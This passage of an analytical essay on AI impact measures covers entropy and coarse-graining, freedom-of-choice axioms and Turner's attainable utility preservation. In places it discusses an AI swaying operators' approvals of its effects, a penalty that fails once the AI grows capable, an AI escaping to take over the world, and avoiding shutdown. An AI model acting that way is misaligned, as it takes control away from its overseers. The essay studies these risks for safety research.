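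The random process succeeds once in a thousand times, and in those worlds the owners also get rich, spend money and tell their friends. These consequences appear on both sides of the comparison and cancel out. If the AI also broke into the stock exchange, that would appear on only one side. The designers therefore only have to define a sign of success, without listing the consequences of getting rich or saying which ones are acceptable. Armstrong and Levinstein think this is much easier than defining every harm. The sign can be crude because it only selects which worlds to compare. If the AI's goal were to cause the announcement, it might force somebody to make it.

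The same method would let people notice that their cars had been painted pink, since they would also notice if human painters had done it. It works less well for a cure for cancer. Armstrong and Levinstein want success without the AI to be reasonably likely, because the comparison is reassuring only if the worlds where that happens are fairly ordinary. A cure next year without the AI might be so unlikely that it would happen only in very strange worlds, perhaps ones where somebody had built a more dangerous AI.

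The power plant example also remains a problem. An AI that prevents every radioactive release during shutdown changes the probability of a release by only 0.01 if 1% of ordinary shutdowns cause one, but by 0.6 if 60% do. In the second case, the measure counts the AI's precautions as a large side effect.

### Permitting a few effects, or asking

Arbital suggests accepting that some value judgements are necessary and keeping them few. Perhaps each task has only a handful of further effects that people want to allow. For the cancer cure, the designers could permit patients to feel healthier and more people to be alive and using resources. The AI would minimize all other effects.

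However, the permitted effects would also change other variables among the billions being measured. If more people are alive, house prices, pension funds and election results will all change, and each may be one of the measured variables. If the designers permitted those changes one by one, the list of permitted effects would no longer be short. Permitting whatever follows from a larger population would be quicker, but it would recreate the loophole that allowed the self-copying machines, since it would exempt a plan that harmed people through the housing market.

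Alternatively, the AI could list the largest effects of its plan in order of size, and its operators could approve or reject them. The measure would then only have to capture every large effect, and the operators would use their own values to judge which were good or bad. How well this works depends partly on how many effects people can review.

It also depends on the weights, because they determine the order of the list. If size means mass displaced, a shift in the planets' orbits goes to the top and the death of everyone on Earth comes far below it. Operators who read only the first hundred items might never reach the item about those deaths. Arbital raises a further concern about any procedure in which people approve effects. An AI that plans across many tasks could gain by influencing people's answers, so the designers would need to make sure it had no preference about those answers.

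### When everything exceeds the limit

Each added variable makes it harder for the AI to cause a disaster unnoticed, but also harder for it to do anything else. If the penalty is the largest change in any one variable, for example, adding a variable can raise the penalty but never lower it.

Suppose a useful piece of work has a one-in-a-billion chance of pushing any given variable past the permitted limit, and the variables are independent. With a thousand variables, the work will almost certainly stay within the limit. With twenty billion, it will push about twenty past the limit on average, and the chance that it pushes none past is about 2 in a billion. The figures are only illustrative, since real variables are not independent. But a list of variables long enough to detect every disaster may also rule out all useful work.

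Armstrong and Levinstein take seriously the possibility that the mere fact that an AI had done something might reach the news, and that people's reactions might affect economic policy, philosophy and the future development of AI. No value of μ would then be both safe and useful, because the AI could only do nothing or have a large impact.

Even if a good value exists, people who lower μ step by step might miss it. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that a million small reductions might leave the AI idle and the next one might make it dangerous. Naiff and Goel add that the operators may not realize when they have gone too far, because the AI may foresee long-term effects of its actions that the operators do not.

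A penalty that is too inclusive can also have no effect. If every action already has the maximum impact, every action gets the same penalty, and the AI chooses as if there were none. Arbital warns that this might not show up in testing. A weak AI's simple model of the world would include few links between its actions and distant events, so it would appear to keep its impact low. As the AI became more capable, its model might come to include some effect of every action on everything else, and the penalty would then stop restraining it.

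Naiff and Goel prefer too much caution to too little. An AI that overestimates its impact does less useful work but stays within safe limits. How much useful work people are willing to lose depends on what they need the AI for.

The designers could allow the AI to do some of its work again by deleting from the measure the variables that the work disturbs. They would delete the AI's electricity consumption because its circuits need electricity, but they would delete the number of cancer deaths because they want that number to fall. Once the measure omits cancer deaths, the AI can also increase them without penalty, unless other variables register the change. To permit only a decrease, the designers have to specify in the measure that fewer deaths are better.

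Armstrong and Levinstein propose a way to get one large effect out of AIs that each have a low impact. In their example, people want to use a laser to deflect an asteroid heading for the Earth. They ask one AI, Alice, for the target's horizontal coordinate and another, Bob, for the vertical one. Alice's penalty covers only worlds in which Bob is off. In those worlds the laser misses without the vertical coordinate, so giving the correct horizontal one changes very little. Bob's penalty likewise covers only worlds in which Alice is off, so both answer correctly and the laser hits. If Alice tried to escape and take over the world, her penalty would still be high, because that would have a large impact even with Bob off.

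This works only while neither AI can see that the other is running. If they were robots that could meet, each would have to act as if the other were off while watching it move. Armstrong and Levinstein expect the robots' behaviour to become undefined in that case. The designers also have to know beforehand that they want the asteroid deflected, so that they can divide the job into two harmless halves.

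## Can physics or prediction pick the level of description?

Adding variables to the list does not settle how much each one should count, so designers might look to physics for an answer. Physicists describe a glass of water by its temperature and volume instead of the positions of some 10²⁵ molecules, and they chose those quantities without consulting people's preferences. If physical facts make some descriptions better than others, designers could take f from physics without relying on people's wishes.

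Whether physics picks the level of description is an old dispute that grew out of a puzzle about time. The basic laws of motion work equally well in both directions of time, so a film of two molecules colliding looks just as plausible in reverse. Yet a film of an egg smashing on the floor looks wrong in reverse, because smashed eggs never reassemble.

### Why entropy rises only after coarse-graining

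Entropy, in the version that the physicist J. Willard Gibbs used, measures how widely the probabilities spread over a system's microstates. If microstate i has probability pᵢ, then, leaving out a constant,

S = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Suppose a system has 16 microstates, which a physicist sorts into four cells of four. It starts in the first cell, with a probability of 1/4 for each of the four microstates there, so its fine-grained entropy S is ln 4, or about 1.39. The laws of motion are reversible, so they never carry two microstates to the same one. Suppose they carry the four possible microstates into four different cells. The system is still in one of four microstates, each with a probability of 1/4, so S is still 1.39. In an isolated system, the fine-grained entropy never changes.

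If the physicist keeps only the probability of each cell and spreads it evenly over the microstates inside, each of the 16 microstates gets a probability of 1/16, and the entropy is ln 16, about 2.77. The coarse-grained entropy has doubled. Gibbs compared this process to a drop of ink in water. The ink keeps the same volume as it stretches into fine threads, but from a distance the whole glass looks pale blue.

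This rise in entropy appears only when the physicist averages within cells, so some critics concluded that it has no physical meaning. Jaynes (1965), in *Gibbs vs Boltzmann Entropies*, called the averaging "artificial" and pointed out that the averaged and original probabilities predict the same pressure, volume and temperature. The difference between the two entropies therefore reflects how someone drew the cells, not anything an experiment could measure.

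Jaynes thought he could prove, without any averaging, that entropy never falls. His argument counts microstates. Suppose an experiment always takes a system from one set of instrument readings to another. Every microstate that fits the first readings must end up as one that fits the second. Since no two microstates merge, at least as many microstates must fit the second readings as fit the first.

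The same count limits what an agent can undo. If a spill moves a system from a cell of four microstates to a cell of eight, a fixed clean-up procedure can return at most four of the eight to the original cell. If all eight are equally likely, the procedure works at most half the time. To do better, the agent has to learn more about the microstate or move the disorder somewhere else, as a refrigerator does. This argument doesn't use anyone's preferences, but it assumes that someone has already drawn the two cells. Jaynes dropped the averaging but still used instrument readings to sort microstates into cells.

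Jaynes accepted this. His example was a crystal of Rochelle salt, which one physicist might study by varying temperature and pressure, and another by varying temperature, strain and electric polarization. Each set of experiments gives the crystal a different entropy function. Jaynes wrote that asking for the crystal's entropy is meaningless until someone says which quantities define its state, and he called entropy "anthropomorphic" for this reason. Grad (1961) had made a similar point, writing that the proper choice of entropy depends on factors including the phenomena under study, the available precision and "the interests of the individual".

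### Does a chosen description still describe the world?

The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum used coarse-grained entropy to help explain why time has a direction, which a quantity that existed only in people's heads could not do. He therefore wanted to resist calling it "anthropomorphic". In *Is the coarse-grained entropy of classical statistical mechanics an anthropomorphism?* (1973), he stated the strong form of the objection, that whether entropy rises or falls depends on the size of the cells people choose. He answered that a scientific realist can still accept coarse-grained entropy as a feature of the physical world.

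The 16 microstates illustrate one way to be a realist about coarse-grained entropy. Suppose a second physicist merges the four cells into two cells of eight microstates each. The entropy then starts at ln 8, or about 2.08, and rises to 2.77. The two physicists get different rises only because they have described the system differently. Anyone who uses the second partition will get the second answer, whatever answer they would prefer.

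Robertson (2018), in *Asymmetry, Abstraction, and Autonomy*, borrows a distinction between two senses of "objective". The word can mean that different people agree, or that the matter does not depend on human thought. Coarse-grained entropy is objective in the first sense once everyone uses the same cells. Whether it is objective in the second sense is disputed, because somebody had to choose the cells.

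On a realist reading of entropy, "reversible under f" is a fact about the world for any level of description f, but the designers of an AI still have to choose which f to use.

### What an agent can do and what people want

Grad's list includes the precision of the instruments and the interests of the person using them. Both vary from person to person, but engineers can inspect precision because it is part of an agent's means, while interests are a matter of what people want.

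Myrvold (2020), in *The Science of ΘΔcs*, bases entropy entirely on means, defining it relative to a class of possible manipulations, such as moving a piston or connecting a gas to a heat source. Somebody chooses the class, but "nature chooses the response to those manipulations," and he thinks it is a mistake to call the result subjective. The manipulations need not be ones that humans can carry out. Climate scientists, for example, vary volcanic emissions in their models, although nobody can control a real volcano's emissions.

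His main example is a box with a partition down the middle and a gas on each side, at the same temperature and pressure. Removing the partition lets the gases mix. If they are different gases and the class includes pistons that let one through but not the other, entropy rises, because the pistons could have extracted work from the mixing. With half a mole of each gas at room temperature, the lost work is about 1.7 kilojoules, enough to lift a 10-kilogram suitcase more than 17 metres. If the gases differ only in colour, and nothing in the class can exploit colour, entropy stays the same even though the change is visible.

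By contrast, the droplets suspended in a can of paint may all differ slightly in how many atoms they contain. But if no available tool can act on those differences, letting two halves of the can mix does not raise the entropy. If it did, people could lower and raise the entropy just by sliding a divider in and out.

Myrvold turns this into a rule that two states are equivalent when every manipulation in the class produces the same expected work and heat exchange for both. This coarse-graining depends on an agent's means, not on anyone's values. Designers could extend it from work and heat to any response the robot can produce or detect, and so get an f without asking what people want.

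This f would work badly for the owners of the three buckets. A robot without a salt sensor could refill the factory's bucket from the pool and count its action as reversed. A robot with a very sensitive chemical analyser would have to restore traces in plain water that nobody had ever noticed. Neither robot would protect the widow's bucket from a chemically identical refill, because the new water would respond to every tool as the old water did.

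Some limits hold whatever an agent's means are. Wallace (2023), in *Thermodynamics with and without irreversibility*, treats a coarse-graining as a statement of how much control an agent has. An agent with finer control can reduce an entropy that one with coarser control could only hold constant or increase. But no agent can run a repeating process whose only result is to turn heat into work, and Wallace argues that this limit follows from microscopic physics even without coarse-graining. The limit is neutral between all human preferences, but it concerns only how much work an agent can get from heat. It does not determine whether one bucket of water is an acceptable substitute for another.

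### Descriptions that have laws of their own

Robertson rejects the idea that physicists choose their cells to match the precision of their instruments. They don't check a microscope's resolution before writing an equation for how gases spread, and a better microscope probably wouldn't make them change it. Matching the instruments also doesn't guarantee a usable law, because how some sets of observable quantities change depends on details that the description leaves out.

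She thinks a coarse-graining is good if its variables obey laws of their own, a property she calls autonomy. One of her examples is the centre of mass of everyone in Cambridge. This point is well defined, but it is useless as a description if the only way to predict where it will go is to follow each person and average again. In the Game of Life, by contrast, a computer switches the squares of a grid on and off by a simple rule, and a pattern called a glider moves across the grid at a quarter of the maximum possible speed. Anyone who knows this can often predict where a glider will be without working out what each square does.

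Autonomy also explains when a coarse-graining fails. Jaynes and Robertson both discuss the spin-echo experiment, which Hahn reported in 1950. A sample's overall magnetism disappears as its atoms fall out of step, then returns after a radio pulse. A sample without that history also shows no overall magnetism, but the same pulse would not produce an echo. A description that records only overall magnetism puts both samples in the same cell, so it cannot predict how each will respond to the pulse.

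On this view, physicists discover which descriptions work. They can propose any cells they like, but only some yield laws. Robertson concedes that people's interests and abilities may influence which descriptions they find useful. A creature small enough to handle single molecules might not notice that entropy tends to rise. She argues only that entropy depends on people no more than other quantities in science do, which leaves open how much they all depend on people.

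### A test for autonomy

Robertson works with equations for probability densities, but the idea carries over to partitions.

**A partition f is autonomous if, for any two cells A and B, every microstate in A has the same probability of being in B one step later.**

Someone who knows only the present cell can then predict the next cell as well as someone who knows the exact microstate. Most real descriptions meet this standard only approximately. For example, a few possible arrangements of the molecules in lukewarm water would cause it to separate into hot and cold halves, but they are so rare that physicists can ignore them.

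The two useless extremes are both autonomous. If f has a single cell, the next cell is certain to be that one. If every microstate has its own cell, no cell contains two microstates that could behave differently, assuming that the laws of physics and the exact present state fix the probabilities of what comes next. So a designer who asks only for an autonomous partition may get one that permits everything or forbids everything.

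Between the extremes, the test can pick out the wrong differences. Suppose a British traffic light moves one signal at each step, from red to red-and-amber, then green, then amber, then back to red.

| Partition | Autonomous? |
|---|---|
| All four signals in one cell | Yes |
| Red or green / red-and-amber or amber | Yes, because it alternates every step |
| Green / any other signal | No, because only red-and-amber leads to green |
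| Each signal in its own cell | Yes |

A driver mainly needs to know whether the light is green, but the partition that separates green from not green fails the test. A partition that puts red and green in the same cell passes it perfectly.

The test also doesn't pick a unique answer. If the world contains n parts that never affect each other, a description that records any selection of them is autonomous. With 20 such parts there are 2²⁰ selections, or just over a million, and only some of these include the widow's bucket. Autonomy does favour some groupings of states over others, which breaks the tie in the ugly duckling theorem, but a great many groupings still pass the test.

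The test is more useful to designers who already know one difference that matters. They could start with "green or not green" and split the cells only as far as the test requires. They have to separate red-and-amber from the other "not green" states because it leads to green. They then have to separate red from amber because only red leads to red-and-amber. Once the designers have chosen the first distinction, the way the light works determines the rest. In a larger system, this procedure could save them from listing everything that affects what they care about, although they would still need to choose a first distinction.

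### Trading detail against simplicity

To exclude the extremes, designers can require that a description predict a lot without recording much. One simple way is to give each partition a score:

score = (bits of information that the present cell gives about the next cell) − β × (bits needed to record the present cell)

The number β is the price of detail. The one-cell partition records nothing and predicts nothing, so it scores 0.

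Suppose a room has twelve independent yes-or-no features, each equally likely to be yes or no, so each takes one bit to record. One is whether a vase is whole. This never changes, so recording it gives one bit of information about the next minute. Ten are details of the air currents, which are as random as coin flips each minute, so recording them gives no information about the next. The last is whether a child is in the room. This has an 11% chance of changing each minute, so recording it gives about half a bit.

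The vase adds 1 − β to the score, each air current adds −β, and the child adds 0.5 − β. Any β between 0 and 1 therefore includes the vase and excludes the air currents. These two results don't require knowing what people want or setting β precisely. This is a success for prediction, because under the finest description the movement of the air made even standing still count as irreversible.

But whether the best description includes the child depends on β and on the length of a step. At β = 0.4 it includes the child, and at β = 0.6 it includes only the vase. With hourly steps, almost any value of β excludes the child, because knowing whether the child is in the room now barely helps predict whether the child will be there in an hour.

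Designers could set β by how much memory the machine has, and the length of a step by how fast it acts. Both are facts about the machine's capabilities, so it could choose a partition without information about values. But the choice of partition would still determine whether the child counts. The score rewards features that last and are easy to predict, but people also care about things that are brief and hard to predict. The score could therefore favor a scratch on a stone, which may last for centuries, over a last conversation with a dying parent, which is over in an hour.

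Physics offers a more specific candidate for the lasting features. Gell-Mann and Hartle (2006), in *Quasiclassical Coarse Graining and Thermodynamic Entropy*, point out that quantum theory allows many coarse descriptions, some incompatible with others, and no useful finest one. They single out descriptions that average energy, momentum and similar quantities over small volumes. Because these quantities are conserved, or nearly so, the averages change predictably and obey equations of their own. That explains why a description in terms of tables and water works well. But this kind of description covers the gravel beside the pool as thoroughly as the bucket, and its averages do not record whose bath the water came from.

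Neural networks also learn descriptions that help them predict. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that different networks' descriptions converge as the networks become more capable, an idea known as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Later work supports a narrower version. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that the robust similarity is in which items the networks place close together. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) extended this to how items connect overall, but found that convergence weakens when the distances between them must also match. An impact measure needs those distances to quantify how large a change is. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters and found that they represent their inputs similarly but differ in how they turn these representations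 into decisions. Untrained networks with random weights were even more alike than trained ones, so some of the similarity comes from their shared design. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that a similar internal structure does not prove that two networks represent the same things. If the hypothesis holds, designers could rely on an AI to have familiar concepts such as "bucket", "widow" and "gravel" without defining them, but they would still have to specify that the widow matters more than the gravel.

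### Hobson's reply to the bucket

In the comments on Armstrong's post, Donald Hobson tried to turn prediction into a working test of reversibility. He started by observing that some facts stay useful for prediction longer than others. In a solar system with a few massive bodies and a lot of dust, the total energy stays useful forever, and the positions of the massive bodies stay useful for a long time. The speeds of random dust specks soon become almost useless, and a scrambled code computed from the exact position of every object is useless within a second.

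Hobson calls the lasting kind "good descriptive measures." His robot has one hour to act and a second hour to reverse what it did. At the end, the test compares every good descriptive measure with the value it would have had if the robot had done nothing. An action is reversible if some course of action in the second hour would bring all the measures approximately back to those values. The robot need not take that course, and Hobson suggests that a person might have a button to order the reversal.

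He then changes the example so that the water in the factory's bucket will go into a nuclear reactor, which will explode if the salt balance is slightly wrong. Nobody will notice that the robot has refilled the bucket from the pool. The other bucket holds plain water that somebody is about to tip into the pool anyway. The two buckets look the same when the robot kicks them, but the later difference is an exploded reactor in one case and a slightly different pattern of eddies in the other. Under the test, the robot may refill the second bucket from the pool but not the first, and applying the test requires no information about what people want.

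Armstrong replied that this was close to asking whether the world had returned to the same macrostate, a set of physical states that look alike on a large scale. He agreed that reversibility resembles entropy in this way, but said that what people count as the same does not follow entropy. Purple-tinted alcohol can replace the water if someone needs a liquid of any kind, but nothing can replace it if it is the husband's bath water.

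In these examples, the amount of physical change doesn't match how much the change matters to the person affected. Replacing water with alcohol changes many lasting physical quantities, yet the owner is satisfied. Replacing the bath water with ordinary water of the same composition changes almost none, yet the widow has lost everything she valued about it. Changing the size of the cells can't correct both errors, because a finer description would make the alcohol even less acceptable and a coarser one would make the bath water even easier to replace.

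Armstrong also asked whether people would have to judge which effects were "significant". Hobson said they would not, and offered two simpler rules. Under the first, the robot's action and its reversal should make no difference worth tracking in the robot's model of the world. Under the second, the action and its reversal should not knowably affect large amounts of energy.

The first rule depends on what "worth tracking" means. Hobson adds that the rule assumes a sensible value of information, but information has value only for some purpose. A robot whose only goal is to cross the pool has no use for information about the reactor's condition tomorrow. To make it track the reactor, the designers would have to give it other purposes, and they would need a way to choose those purposes.

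### How far does energy go?

The energy rule avoids this problem because energy has the same definition for everyone. It also clearly separates Hobson's two buckets. Ten kilograms of water swirling at half a metre per second carries about 1 joule, whereas a large reactor produces about 3 billion joules of heat every second.

The word "knowably" limits the rule to effects the robot can predict. Any movement of its arm might disturb the air in a way that eventually causes a hurricane, but it is equally likely to prevent one. If the chance of each is q and a hurricane involves energy E, the expected change is qE − qE = 0, so the robot can move freely. If it works out exactly how to twitch its elbow to cause a hurricane, the two chances no longer cancel and the rule forbids the twitch. The robot may also shuffle a pack of cards that is already well shuffled, even if the new order will later have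 huge effects, because it cannot foresee them. Hobson says the rule would also stop it from setting off nuclear weapons or releasing tiny machines that copy themselves until they cover the Earth.

These are the disasters that matter most to many people who work on impact measures, and the rule identifies them without anyone teaching the robot what a disaster is. Armstrong's bath water example is not an objection to a rule with that limited aim. But the rule works only as well as the robot's predictions. A robot that does not realize the water is going to a reactor would not predict a large effect, so it would have nothing to avoid. Hobson called his original proposal a rough sketch, and said he would not be surprised if some technique of this kind worked or if none did.

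Energy also ranks harms poorly. A person at rest gives off about 100 watts of heat. If the robot killed someone, the missing body heat over the following year would be about 3 billion joules, roughly the energy in 100 litres of petrol. Including the energy the victim would have used to drive, fly and heat a home would usually make a rich person's death count for more than a poor person's. A limit strict enough to prevent one death would also stop the robot from doing much ordinary work with fuel and machinery, and from restarting a power station after a blackout.

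Many serious losses involve very little energy. Deleting the only copy of a family's photographs takes less energy than boiling a kettle, and so does locking people out of their home by changing the front door lock and throwing away the keys.

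## Does counting open options avoid the choice?

Deleting a family's photographs or changing the lock on their door removes an option they had, such as looking at the pictures or going home. Some measures therefore count how many states the agent can still reach, or how many goals it could still achieve, rather than checking whether the old state can return. This is close to Sunstein's economic reading of "irreversible", on which permanence matters because it removes options. In the small world of the four-output AI, counting reachable states was enough to distinguish a war from a yellow light.

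A count also allows for degrees of irreversibility. A robot that has to break an egg to make an omelette gets a larger penalty if it also sets fire to the kitchen. But to count states, someone first has to decide what makes two states different.

### A piano and five books

A household robot can save time either by permanently breaking a piano (action X) or by gluing five books together in one order (action Y). Before it does either, it can leave the piano whole or break it, and it can put the books in any order.

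Suppose the description records only whether the piano works. There are two states, and the robot can reach both. After X it can reach only one, so X loses 1 of 2 states. After Y it can still reach both, so Y loses none.

Now suppose the description also records the order of the books. Five books have 5! = 120 possible orders, so there are 240 states. After X, the robot can still put the books in any order, which leaves 120 states. After Y, the order is fixed and only the piano can change, which leaves 2.

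| What the description records | Reachable at first | Lost through X | Lost through Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| The piano | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| The piano and the order of the books | 240 | 120 | 238 |

A robot that has to take one of the shortcuts glues the books under the first description and breaks the piano under the second. Here the finer description reverses the ranking of two actions. In other cases, a finer description could turn a reversible action into an irreversible one.

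The same thing happens with any two independent features. If one has *a* possible values and the other has *b*, there are *ab* states. Freezing the first feature leaves *b* states reachable, and freezing the second leaves *a*, so freezing the feature with more recorded values always counts as worse. The piano had 2 values and the books had 120. If the designers recorded whether each of the piano's 88 keys was in tune, the piano would have 2⁸⁸ values, or about 3 × 10²⁶, and breaking it would again be the greater loss.

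Some comparisons come out the same whatever the description.

*Claim.* If every state the agent can reach after action Z is also reachable after action X, then under any description the agent can reach at least as many cells after X as after Z.

*Proof.* Take any cell the agent can enter after Z. It contains a state that the agent can reach after Z, and the agent could also reach that state after X. The same cell is therefore within reach after X. ∎

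A robot that has broken the piano can still burn the house down later, but a robot that has burnt the house down can't get back to a house with a broken piano. If nobody distinguishes one heap of ashes from another, the fire counts as at least as bad as the broken piano under every description. This helps with disasters that close off nearly everything, but not with the choice between the piano and the books, because each of those actions leaves the robot able to reach states that the other rules out.

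### Three axioms that lead to counting

Economists have studied counts like this as measures of freedom. They call the options open to a person an opportunity set and ask when one set offers more freedom than another. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proved that three plausible axioms leave only one answer. Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001), in *Ranking Sets of Objects*, give the axioms in roughly this form:

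- **No choice:** any two sets with a single option each offer the same freedom.
- **Expansion:** a set of two different options offers more freedom than either option alone.
- **Independence:** if two sets both gain the same new option, the ranking between them stays as it was.

Any transitive ranking that satisfies all three must rank sets by the number of options they contain.

The household example shows how the proof works. Under the no-choice axiom, a person who can only play the piano is as free as a person who can only shelve the books in order 2. If both people gain the option of shelving the books in order 1, they are still equally free under the independence axiom. So a choice between playing the piano and shelving the books offers as much freedom as a choice between two ways of arranging the same five books. Repeating this step shows that any two sets of options of the same size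 offer equal freedom, and the expansion axiom then ranks larger sets above smaller ones.

The independence axiom prevents a new option from counting for less when the set already contains something very similar. This problem is easy to miss because the axiom looks like a rule of fair comparison. Pattanaik and Xu themselves noted that a blue car and a train seem to offer more freedom than a blue car and a red car, as Garnett (2015) reports in *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets*. They called the principle of counting "naive".

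The axioms also don't specify what belongs on the list of options. Ryan (2012), in *Freedom of Opportunity*, takes that list as given, as is usual in this literature. The theorem applies equally to the list of 2 states and the list of 240.

In 2000, Pattanaik and Xu proposed a remedy. According to Ryan, they start from a statement of which pairs of options are similar. They then divide the options into groups whose members all resemble one another, merge groups wherever they can, and count the groups. If all 120 orders of the books count as similar, Y involves no loss and X is the greater loss. But these groups are the cells of a coarse-graining, so somebody has to choose the description before counting.

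Even a complete list of similar pairs may not determine how many distinct options there are. Suppose a shop sells four shades of blue, from pale to dark, and each resembles only its neighbours. Pairing the two paler shades and the two darker ones gives two groups. Pairing the two middle shades gives three, because the palest and the darkest do not resemble each other. Choosing between two and three requires a further rule.

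Options that vary continuously raise the problem in another form, because there are infinitely many of them. Barberà and colleagues mention ranking sets of such options by volume rather than by number. Suppose one loudspeaker can play at any power from 1 to 10 watts and another from 10 to 100 watts. The second has ten times the range in watts, but the ranges are equal in decibels, which rise by 10 whenever the power is multiplied by 10.

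### How counting resembles a guess about what people want

A theorem in Kreps's *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979) shows that a count of options has more in common with an account of wishes than it seems to. The count looks neutral because it doesn't refer to anyone's wishes.

Imagine someone who picks a restaurant today and a dish tomorrow. She thinks a menu is never worse for having more dishes. She may also prefer a menu with both fish and meat to a menu with only one of them, which would be odd if she already knew what she would order. Finally, her ranking is consistent in one respect: if adding some dishes to a menu makes it no better, adding them to a longer version of that menu makes it no better either. Kreps proved that anyone who ranks a finite collection of menus in this way behaves as if she were uncertain about her own future tastes. The value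 she puts on a set of options A can be written as

V(A) = Σₛ max over x in A of uₛ(x)

Here s is a taste she might turn out to have, and uₛ(x) is the value of option x to someone with that taste. To get V(A), we take the value of the best option in A for each possible taste and add these values up.

Plain counting is a special case of this formula. If there is one taste for each option, and each taste assigns 1 to its own option and 0 to every other, then each option in A contributes 1 and V(A) is the number of options in A.

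Counting the household's 240 states is therefore like giving equal weight to 240 imaginary people, each of whom will accept only one condition of the piano and one order of the books. Half of them want the piano broken. If the designers leave the books out of the description, two people remain, one who wants a working piano and one who wants a broken one. The designers' choice of description thus determines which of these people are served.

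A robot could count states with no data about people, and its measure would then meet Shah's requirement that an impact measure be value-agnostic. The theorem does not show that designers must consult anyone first. But the count will protect what people want only if their wishes are spread over the options in roughly the way it implies, and they may not be if, for example, nobody in the house cares about the order of the books.

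A ranking of menus doesn't reveal these weights completely. In Kreps's model, different collections of tastes can produce the same ranking. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, removed some of this ambiguity by considering a richer set of choices. Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, points out that the standard models cannot separate a person's tastes from her beliefs about which taste she will have. A 10% chance of a taste that values the fish at 10 adds as much to the menu as a 50% chance of a taste that values it at 2, because each contribution is a probability multiplied by a value, as the best penalty for kicking a bucket was.

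### Can anyone measure freedom without valuing the options?

Philosophers have argued about this question for decades. If freedom means, as Isaiah Berlin put it, "how many doors are open", it seems people could measure it by counting doors.

Charles Taylor argued against measuring freedom by counting options in *What's wrong with negative liberty* (1979), where he compared Britain with communist Albania. Albania had banned religion, but it had far fewer traffic lights. Since most people stop at lights much more often than they worship, a count of restricted acts might show that Albanians were freer. Taylor thought this conclusion absurd, because worship matters far more to people than driving without stopping. He concluded that nobody can say how free people are without judging which of their purposes are important.

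The economist Amartya Sen objected to the no-choice axiom. In a passage that Barberà and colleagues quote, he imagines wanting to go home from the office on foot. In one case he may only hop home on one leg, and in the other he may only walk normally. Each case offers one option, so under the axiom he is equally free in both. Sen replies that he plainly has more effective freedom when he can walk, because he would choose to walk. By similar reasoning, someone who can already walk home gains little from also being allowed to hop.

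Discounting hopping while keeping the rest of the system is hard. Jones and Sugden tried to do so by proposing that adding an option increases freedom if some reasonable person in the chooser's position would prefer it to everything already in the set, and otherwise makes no difference. If every reasonable person prefers walking to hopping, then adding hopping to a set that already contains walking makes no difference.

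1. Adding walking to a set that contains only hopping increases freedom, so {walk, hop} is better than {hop}.
2. Under the no-choice axiom, {hop} is equal to {walk}.
3. Adding hopping to a set that contains only walking makes no difference, so {walk} is equal to {walk, hop}.

Together these assumptions imply that {walk, hop} is better than itself. Anyone who wants to ignore options that no reasonable person would choose has to give up another assumption, such as the no-choice axiom, and say what reasonable people want. A machine would therefore need information about preferences, though not necessarily those of any particular owner.

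Ian Carter defends a measure that does not use such information. He distinguishes the value of being free to do a particular thing from the value of freedom as such, which he calls non-specific. Garnett lists several reasons to think freedom has non-specific value. One is that people can be wrong about which options are good, so they should keep others as insurance. Turner wanted impact measures to be value-agnostic mainly for a similar reason.

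Carter proposed to measure freedom by how far a person can physically change the world. He hoped this would also keep similar options from inflating the measure. He argued that a shopper who can choose among 21 brands of washing powder is not three times as free as one who can choose among 7, because the first brand already lets her wash her clothes and each further brand adds little more than the freedom to take a different box off the shelf. Matthew Kramer pointed out that Carter's formula did not give this result, because it counted combinations of acts and so counted washing clothes again with every brand. Carter replied that the formula was probably at fault.

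Garnett doubts that a better formula would capture variety either. He compares a list of fifty different wines with a list of fifty merlots. If the bottles, prices and alcohol content are the same, choosing from one list changes the physical world about as much as choosing from the other. Yet most people would say the first list offers a wider choice.

Robert Sugden asked why physics should have priority, when a biologist or an artist would measure change differently. Carter answered that his measure is not value-independent, because he chose it for ethical reasons, including the value of autonomy and progress. He still considers it value-neutral because applying it, like using the blood pressure cuff, does not imply that one way of life is better than another.

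A robot could use a measure like Carter's, and its owners could agree on the result even if they disagreed about everything else. But like Hobson's energy rule, the measure would give almost no weight to the loss of a family's only photographs.

Judging variety takes some knowledge of people's interests, though perhaps not much. Garnett repeats an example from Lawrence Crocker, who says that someone free to be a baseball pitcher or a poet is freer than someone free to be a pitcher or a shortstop, another baseball position. A person who sorted jobs by first letter would disagree, because "pitcher" and "poet" both begin with P. Nobody sorts jobs that way, because the first letter makes no difference to anything people want from a job.

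People who disagree about values often still agree about how different options are. Garnett notes that two people might agree that contraception and abortion differ more than two packets of contraceptives do, yet disagree completely about which pair is worth having. He concludes that a neutral measure of freedom should combine the value of particular options, their variety and their number, with weights that people settle by argument. Work on the variety of options continues, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* lists some from as recently as 2025.

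### Attainable utility preservation

AUP, which Turner introduced in 2018 in *Towards a New Impact Measure*, was his attempt to measure impact without listing states. In a slightly simplified form, the penalty for taking action a in state s is

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ wᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here ∅ means doing nothing. Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the agent could achieve goal i if it took action a now and then did its best to achieve i. The weight wᵢ determines how much goal i counts. The agent checks how its action would change its ability to achieve these extra goals, but it doesn't pursue them.

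Because the penalty uses an absolute value, it counts gains in what the agent can do as well as losses. It applies when the agent spends its resources on one thing and can then do less of everything else. It also applies when the agent acquires resources or finds a way to avoid being shut down, because it can then do more. A count of lost states would leave out these gains, which are what worry people who fear that an AI might take control.

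Turner wrote that impact "isn't about particle positions" or a list of variables. He argued that AUP needs no information about human preferences and no particular way of representing the world. He thought a random set of goals might be enough for an advanced agent, because power is useful for nearly all goals. AUP would therefore detect an action that greatly changes the agent's power, whichever goals the designers drew.

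He expected simpler agents to need more guidance. For a robot on a factory floor, he suggested goals loosely related to cleaning and stacking pallets. The designers wouldn't have to say which effects were good or bad, but they would have to know that floors and pallets matter in a factory. In his own grid worlds, each extra goal was to get the board into one particular state. This arrangement makes Kreps's formula equal to a plain count, and it works in a small grid because the programmer has already left out everything that doesn't matter.

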